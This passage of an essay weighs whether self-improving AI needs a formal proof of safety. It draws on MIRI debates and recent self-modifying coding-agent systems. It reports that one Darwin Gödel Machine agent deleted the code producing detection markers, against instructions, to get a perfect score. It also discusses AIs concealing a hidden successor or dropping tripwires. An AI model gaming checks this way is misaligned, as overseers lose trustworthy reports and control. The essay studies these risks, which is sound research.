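Mathematicians also make mistakes in their statements. OpenAI's release includes a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Hodge's original 1950 version was false. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch found a counterexample about a decade later, and mathematicians now study a version that allows fractions where Hodge had used whole numbers. The false version did no harm, but if a definition of "friendly" were wrong, people might discover the counterexample only after a powerful AI had acted on that definition.

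AI systems can also help translate ordinary language into formal statements. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train them that counts a translation as correct if the system can prove it and if, like the original, it helps prove other statements. This is a reasonable test for mathematics, where thousands of known theorems depend on each other. The test would be risky for safety specifications, because a translation that leaves out a condition is often easier to prove than the correct one.

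Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates disagree. People could then consider each case and reject the candidate that gave the wrong answer. In the sorting example, a single list would be enough to reveal the missing condition. But this method would not find a mistake that both candidates shared.

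## Whether a formal theory is needed

Since nobody can yet supply everything that a proof of friendliness would require, builders might ask whether they could do without the proof, and without any formal theory of when an AI may trust its successor. The case for needing a theory has four premises:

1. Any self-modification could ruin an AI's goals permanently, so small risks add up.
2. Tests of an AI do not show how it will behave once it is much more capable.
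3. Anyone who could not solve the problem with unlimited computing power is not ready to solve it on a real computer.
4. People can't leave the problem for the AI to solve.

If all four premises are true, people need the theory before they build a self-improving AI. MIRI researchers defended the premises, usually one at a time.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, argued about several of these points with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science. Amodei worked in biophysics and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The 62-page transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. MIRI (2014) also published a summary in which each side gave its position in its own words.

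### Risks that add up

If each change to an AI has an independent chance p of permanently ruining its goals, p must be about 1 in 100 billion for the goals to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.99 with n at a billion. Because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny, p is about −ln(0.99) ÷ n, or 0.01005 ÷ 1,000,000,000.

Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. The essay argued for imperfect but practical safety measures, on the grounds that a 40 per cent chance of achieving 40 per cent safety (a 16 per cent chance of a good outcome) is better than a 10 per cent chance of achieving perfect safety. Yudkowsky replied that designers content with 40 per cent would never study the problem closely enough to notice that the risk returns with every change. For example, if an AI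 has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each thousand changes, its chance of surviving ten thousand is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 per cent.

With proofs, the risk of error does not accumulate as an AI modifies itself. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the axioms or the proof checker is wrong, the total risk is 1 per cent whether the AI makes a thousand changes or a billion. Yudkowsky thought such proofs were feasible because an AI's first self-modifications take place inside a computer chip, where nearly everything is predictable.

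The calculation treats every failure as final, but someone might notice a failure and repair it. A commenter on the essay suggested several layers of security, so that a mistake in one would not be fatal. If two layers each miss one failure in ten, independently of each other, together they miss one in a hundred. But if half of what each layer misses is due to an oversight they share, together they miss about one in twenty, and a third layer with the same oversight would hardly help.

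Yudkowsky accepted safety layers, such as tripwires, as a fallback. They might reveal an unsafe design early enough for people to abandon it, but he did not think they could make a bad design work. An AI that could rewrite itself would keep a tripwire only if it preferred to, and nobody knew how to reliably give an AI that preference.

He also argued, in the 2013 conversation, that goals are harder to repair than beliefs. An AI that came to believe that objects fall upwards would make bad predictions, and the parts of it that still worked could detect the fault. If a change altered a tenth of its utility function, no observation would contradict the new part, and the other nine tenths would not show that it was wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on the AI to correct its own goals. People might still notice a change in its behavior and intervene, if they can understand what it is doing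 and are able to stop it.

Some changes also don't threaten the goals. Yudkowsky accepted a learned vision system in a Friendly AI because it would supply beliefs rather than decisions. He wanted much more rigor in the parts that control policy and self-modification. If only a thousand of the billion changes could affect the AI's goals, each of those could have a risk of about 1 in 100,000. The builders would then need a good reason to believe that the other changes were harmless.

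Steinhardt made a different objection in an online discussion, which was that an AI could choose changes that were easy to verify. For example, to check a new control program for a reservoir, it could sort all the reservoir's possible states into a few groups, and draw an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from the starting group to a flood, the program is safe. The diagram is finite, so a computer can check all of it. The method would reject some safe programs, but the AI could look for others.

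A defender of MIRI's work replied that this helps with the next program but not with its distant descendants. The builders of the first AI cannot examine the millionth, which a far more intelligent AI will have designed using principles they do not know. They need a general reason to believe that an AI that builds only safe successors will have safe descendants. The first AI needs one too, and the Löbian obstacle arises when it tries to prove the claim.

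Earlier in the same discussion, the defender asked Steinhardt to imagine a copy of his own brain running on a computer. The copy wants to become superintelligent without losing its values, and considers billions of small changes. The defender expected that if the copy relied on careful human reasoning, it would either make a fatal mistake or realise that it could not be confident enough, and stop.

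Stopping would be a good result if the copy were already capable enough to be useful. Nobody has shown that an AI must modify itself a billion times, and if it made only a hundred changes, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per change would be low enough. The first premise is therefore most convincing for an AI that rewrites itself very often and whose mistakes nobody can reverse.

### Values that correct themselves

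Goertzel thinks an AI's good values may be stable even without a proof that they are. OpenCog, the AI project he founded, combines many separate processes instead of giving the system a single utility function. A defender of his view expected that an AI capable of empathy, with many good early experiences, would eventually question its goals. It would see no point in filling the universe with paperclips, work out what people value, and develop a morality compatible with theirs. Its processes could also evaluate each other, so one faulty goal would not control the rest.

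If this is right, errors need not accumulate. Suppose we could measure the distance d between an AI's values and good values, and that each round of reflection halved this distance but introduced a new error of at most 1. The distance after the next round would then be at most d/2 + 1. An AI that started at 0 would be at most 1 away after the first round, 1.5 after the second, and 1.75 after the third, and it would never reach 2.

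But reflection might lead the AI to different values. A critic pointed out that if we negate a stable set of values, we get another set that is just as stable and would be terrible. A paperclip maximiser can also justify its goal to itself, because valuing paperclips leads to more paperclips. Armstrong's warning about reflective equilibrium also applies, since an AI may settle on values that it approves of but that aren't good.

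Goertzel's defender replied that engineers build water pipes and aircraft without a complete theory of turbulence, and that careful experiments often come before theory. The critic answered that this requires a safe way to experiment. Someone who tries to learn chemistry by experimenting with chlorine trifluoride, which sets fire to many materials on contact, may die before developing a theory.

It is reasonable to expect some AIs to correct small errors in their values, as some people do. But the calculation with d depends on how strong the pull is and where it leads, and a designer would need evidence about both. Most of this evidence would have to come from AIs weak enough to study safely.

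### Tests on a weaker AI

Yudkowsky accepted that statistical guarantees hold when their assumptions are met. Suppose someone draws a thousand balls independently from a barrel whose contents don't change, and all of them are white. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate for such cases, gives a 1 in 1,002 chance that the next ball is another colour. But releasing an AI into the world after ten thousand tests in simulation is not another trial under the same conditions, so this kind of estimate does not apply.

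Yudkowsky returned to the AI that aims at smiles. While it can get smiles only by making people happy, it will make people happy in ten thousand tests. Once it can manufacture smiley faces, the same goal will lead it to do that instead. Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. It would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile, and they thought it strange that anyone would combine such understanding with such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smiley face, but the programmers, who had seen only its behavior, would have guessed its goal wrongly.

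Steinhardt also argued that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail early for a similar reason. For example, an AI trained in a virtual world might have false assumptions about the real one. Yudkowsky agreed that false beliefs would make an AI less dangerous. In his view, however, an AI must work to be Friendly but can work without being Friendly. Coping with change protects an AI's ability to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is.

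Nate Soares described a real case of misleading success in *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay for MIRI. In 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors that a human designer would have needed. The circuit passed its test but would not have worked in a room without the computer. Tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this dependence unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves.

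This shows that a search can succeed for a reason its designers never considered, and that more tests under the same conditions will not reveal that reason. But a test in another room would have exposed the problem, and people found the reason by examining the circuit. Builders might similarly learn what an AI is aiming at by examining its internal workings.

Amodei thought the disagreement depended mainly on how hard this would be. Yudkowsky imagined people asking an AI for a way to cure malaria. The AI designs a facility for making proteins, but includes the code for another AI and labels it as something that makes the cure more efficient. Amodei replied that people could ask the AI to predict what would happen with and without that component, and would notice that the predictions differed greatly. Yudkowsky said this might fail if someone had stopped the AI from predicting more than a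 year ahead to try to prevent long-term plans. He conceded that if Friendly AI turned out to be easier than he expected, it would be because AIs were easier to understand.

MIRI's summary describes the disagreement partly as one between statistical and logical methods. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. But Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning rather than about the world, for example that each change could be expected to improve its handling of probabilities without adding a new, independent chance of error. Muehlhauser compared this to a Mars rover, for which engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that space is an unusually easy environment because there is so little in it.

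Past behavior is not enough, as the second premise states. Builders also need some reason to expect the behavior to continue when the AI becomes more capable. A formal theory might provide one, but so might a good understanding of the AI's internal workings. Greater capability can also undermine a proof, because the AI may find a physical effect that the proof's assumptions ruled out.

### Unlimited computing power first

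Soares argued that researchers should begin with problems they could not solve even if everything were much easier. He imagined programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is just carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, yet nobody would know how to write the program.

By contrast, unlimited computing power would be enough to answer questions about pictures. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture and a question, then scores the answer. A program could consider every possible mechanism for the box, up to some size, and discard those that did not fit the data so far. It would then choose the answer with the highest expected score across the remaining mechanisms, giving simpler ones more weight. No real computer could run this program, but it shows that we understand the problem in principle.

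The same method fails for diamonds because no box provides a score. The program has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep finding them after it learns that atoms are made of smaller particles. An AI counting bird species has the same difficulty when its model changes. According to Soares, problems like this show that researchers are missing a concept that faster computers will not supply.

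He supported this with the history of chess. Shannon's search through the tree of possible moves was far too slow to run in full, but Deep Blue used the same ideas, with many shortcuts, nearly half a century later. Probability theory has been useful in a similar way. Few engineers try to build a perfect reasoner, but the theory helps them state their assumptions and work out where a method will fail.

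A critic replied in the comments that practical AI is more like computer graphics, where programmers combine many approximations, each suited to a particular kind of scene, and judge them by how well they work. The critic added that thinking about unlimited computing power might even mislead researchers. Another commenter suggested that the diamond problem comes partly from imagining an AI with one true model of the world. A real AI would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, so its designers would have to make sure the models fitted together.

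Graphics is a less clear example, however. In 1986, James Kajiya published an equation that describes how light should travel around a scene, and many of the best methods for realistic images approximate its solution. Programmers use many shortcuts, but they know from the equation what they are trying to approximate.

Soares answered with an example from AI. In the 1970s, many programs reasoned from lists of rules and handled uncertainty with improvised methods. Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on each other, and these replaced a whole class of those methods. The critic pointed out that graphical models had replaced the older programs in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks had replaced far more of them.

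Developments since 2015 favor the critic on how to build capable systems. Engineers produced today's language models by training large networks and finding that they worked, not by starting from an ideal reasoner and making it smaller. But these successes do not show that builders can know what a network will do, and Soares worried that people would build powerful systems without understanding why they work.

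Unlimited computing power can also remove the problem researchers want to study, which is how a parent can trust a successor it cannot predict. A parent with enough computing power could run its successor in every possible situation and see what it did. UDT 1.1 avoids the problem similarly, by choosing its whole policy in one calculation. To study trust, researchers have to assume that the parent has plenty of computing power but the successor has more. The third premise is therefore good advice about where to look for missing ideas, but it does not show that builders must find an ideal solution first.

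### Leaving the problem to the AI

In its essay, MIRI accepts that people will eventually leave many technical problems to AI systems. It makes an exception for designing reliable reasoning, because it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner with that task.

Paul Christiano disagrees in an essay on stable self-improvement. He argues that if people can build an AI that reasons about as well as they do and wants what they want, it will also want its successor to be safe, and it can study how to build one with better tools than people have today. So people should concentrate on the first AI and leave later self-modification to it. Karnofsky made a related argument in Open Philanthropy's transcript. He thought Friendly AI was so difficult that people had practically no chance of achieving it without better tools. He said the right "laboratory" would let them experiment on an advanced AI, and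 that pure theory in 2013 was a poor substitute.

One reply is that the AI may have a competence gap, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested. An AI that specialised in mathematics and programming might become very good at improving itself before it could judge the risks. Suppose human engineers need a month to check each month's worth of new designs. If an AI produces designs ten times as fast but checks them only twice as fast, eight months' worth of unchecked designs will pile up every month. A cautious AI would slow down, but only if it understood the danger and its owners let it wait.

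Yudkowsky agreed that this gap was the main issue. He accepted that there would be no advantage in doing the work beforehand if the first AI was as capable as all the mathematicians who might otherwise have worked on the problem, but faster, provided it had not yet modified itself and had a sound way of choosing the goals its successors should keep. But he expected the actual gap to be much larger.

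Christiano thought the relevant gap was between designing a powerful successor AI and designing one that does what the original AI wants. He did not expect the second task to be much harder for an AI that was itself an example of success. Its successor would probably be similar and depend on many of the same insights. The human designers could also explain why the original AI was motivated to do the right thing. For the gap to be dangerous, the AI would have to understand why it was capable but not why it had good motives, even with the designers' help.

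Another participant thought the real disagreement was about whether people could build the first AI and know that it shared their goals. Christiano's argument assumes that they can. Showing that the first AI shares their goals is still a problem of justification, but it may be easier than the one facing an AI that must approve its successor by proof. People can use test results, inspections and debate between AI systems, and do not have to prove that their own reasoning is sound.

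Some of the remaining work would also be easy to check. If an AI proposed a new formal system for trusting successors, people could verify its theorems with a proof checker. Checking that the theorems addressed the right problem would be much harder, because an AI with slightly wrong goals might define safety in a way that fit those goals.

There may not be time for any of this. Yudkowsky expected development to be fast and hard to control, and he doubted that AI systems would be both safe and useful enough to help before someone built a dangerous one. Karnofsky was more hopeful, because people have sometimes agreed to restrict a dangerous technology until they were ready for it. The fourth premise depends on this forecast as well as on facts about logic. People need to solve the problem themselves only if they will have to rely on a self-improving AI before they have a less powerful one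 they can trust to help.

### What self-improving systems rely on now

Working systems that modify themselves use tests instead of proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the original Gödel machine's requirement of proof because they think most changes cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For example, an extra tool might help an AI or confuse it, depending on how the AI was trained.

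Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
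3. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, performance rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Two simpler versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements never helped produce further improvements. The other had no archive, and each change built on the most recent agent.

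The archive weakens the first premise for this system because it keeps the earlier agents, so a bad change is not permanent. The agents also can't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents, which are fixed like the proof checker in Amin's interpreters. Zhang and colleagues suggest allowing such changes in future. Builders could not rely on this protection if an agent escaped it or did irreversible harm before they stopped the agent.

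The tests fall far short of showing the reliability that a billion changes would require. The version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used has 500 tasks. Even if an agent solved them all and we treated them as a random sample of its future work, we could be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate was below about 0.6 per cent, which is about 600 million times the limit of 1 in 100 billion. Zhang and colleagues also note that language models have probably seen SWE-bench problems in their training, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

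The team found that one agent achieved a perfect score without doing what they wanted. They had asked the system to solve a different problem, that agents sometimes falsely claimed to have used a tool. The scoring program detected false claims by looking for special markers in the agent's records. The agent removed the code that produced the markers, despite instructions not to, so the scoring program found nothing wrong. People could discover this because the system kept a record of every change. The example supports Yudkowsky's concern about judging an AI by its results, but also Amodei's hope that people can find the problem by looking inside.

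An agent's high score can mislead even when the agent got it without cheating. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that this does not always hold, so they judge an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Suppose that agent A scores 50 per cent and its descendants average 48, while agent B scores 45 and its descendants average 55. A search based only on current scores would favor A, although B produces better descendants.

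They prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine in their setting. In practice, nobody knows how well all of an agent's possible descendants would perform, so their system estimates the measure from the descendants it has tested. The system outperformed earlier methods on both benchmarks and used less computing time. When they combined the resulting agent with a stronger language model, it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, another set of programming tasks.

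This is a better way to look for agents that will keep improving, and it partly addresses the danger that an edit will help immediately but make later learning worse. It doesn't show whether the descendants have good goals, because it still measures their performance on programming tasks. If a harmful goal did not affect that performance, the search would not select against it.

Other researchers are building similar systems. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys several, including SICA, in which an agent can edit its entire codebase and the agent that scores best on benchmarks makes the next improvement. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) applies what it calls comparative evolution to coding agents. These systems show that an AI can improve itself without a theory of justification. But they have improved at tasks that a computer can score, and people can discard the failures, so they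 are not evidence that the same methods would be safe for an AI that nobody could stop or correct.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI's researchers did not always think that their best-known problem was essential. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle was not a big obstacle to AI. He considered it valuable because it was precise enough for other people to work on and offered a way to start studying agents that reason about themselves. He thought that the eventual theory might avoid it completely. He was puzzled that people kept misunderstanding this, and Steinhardt admitted he had thought Yudkowsky meant that the obstacle was real but minor. Others defended the work partly because it had attracted mathematicians to the field.

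The programme did produce results. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, which Soares, then running MIRI, counted as serious progress on two or perhaps three of the organisation's main open problems. By then, MIRI was dividing its research between its 2014 agenda and a new one led by Jessica Taylor.

In 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI would shift its priorities to policy and public communication. MIRI had come to think technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, given how quickly AI was becoming more capable. A reader who welcomed the change concluded that if people cannot speed up safety work, they have to slow down capabilities work.

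This was a judgement about time, and MIRI did not say that a formal theory was unnecessary. Someone who accepts all four premises could support the new policy because, if builders need the theory first and it is decades away, they should not build the AI yet. A critic who thinks tests and inspection could be enough might also want a slowdown, since those methods take time too.
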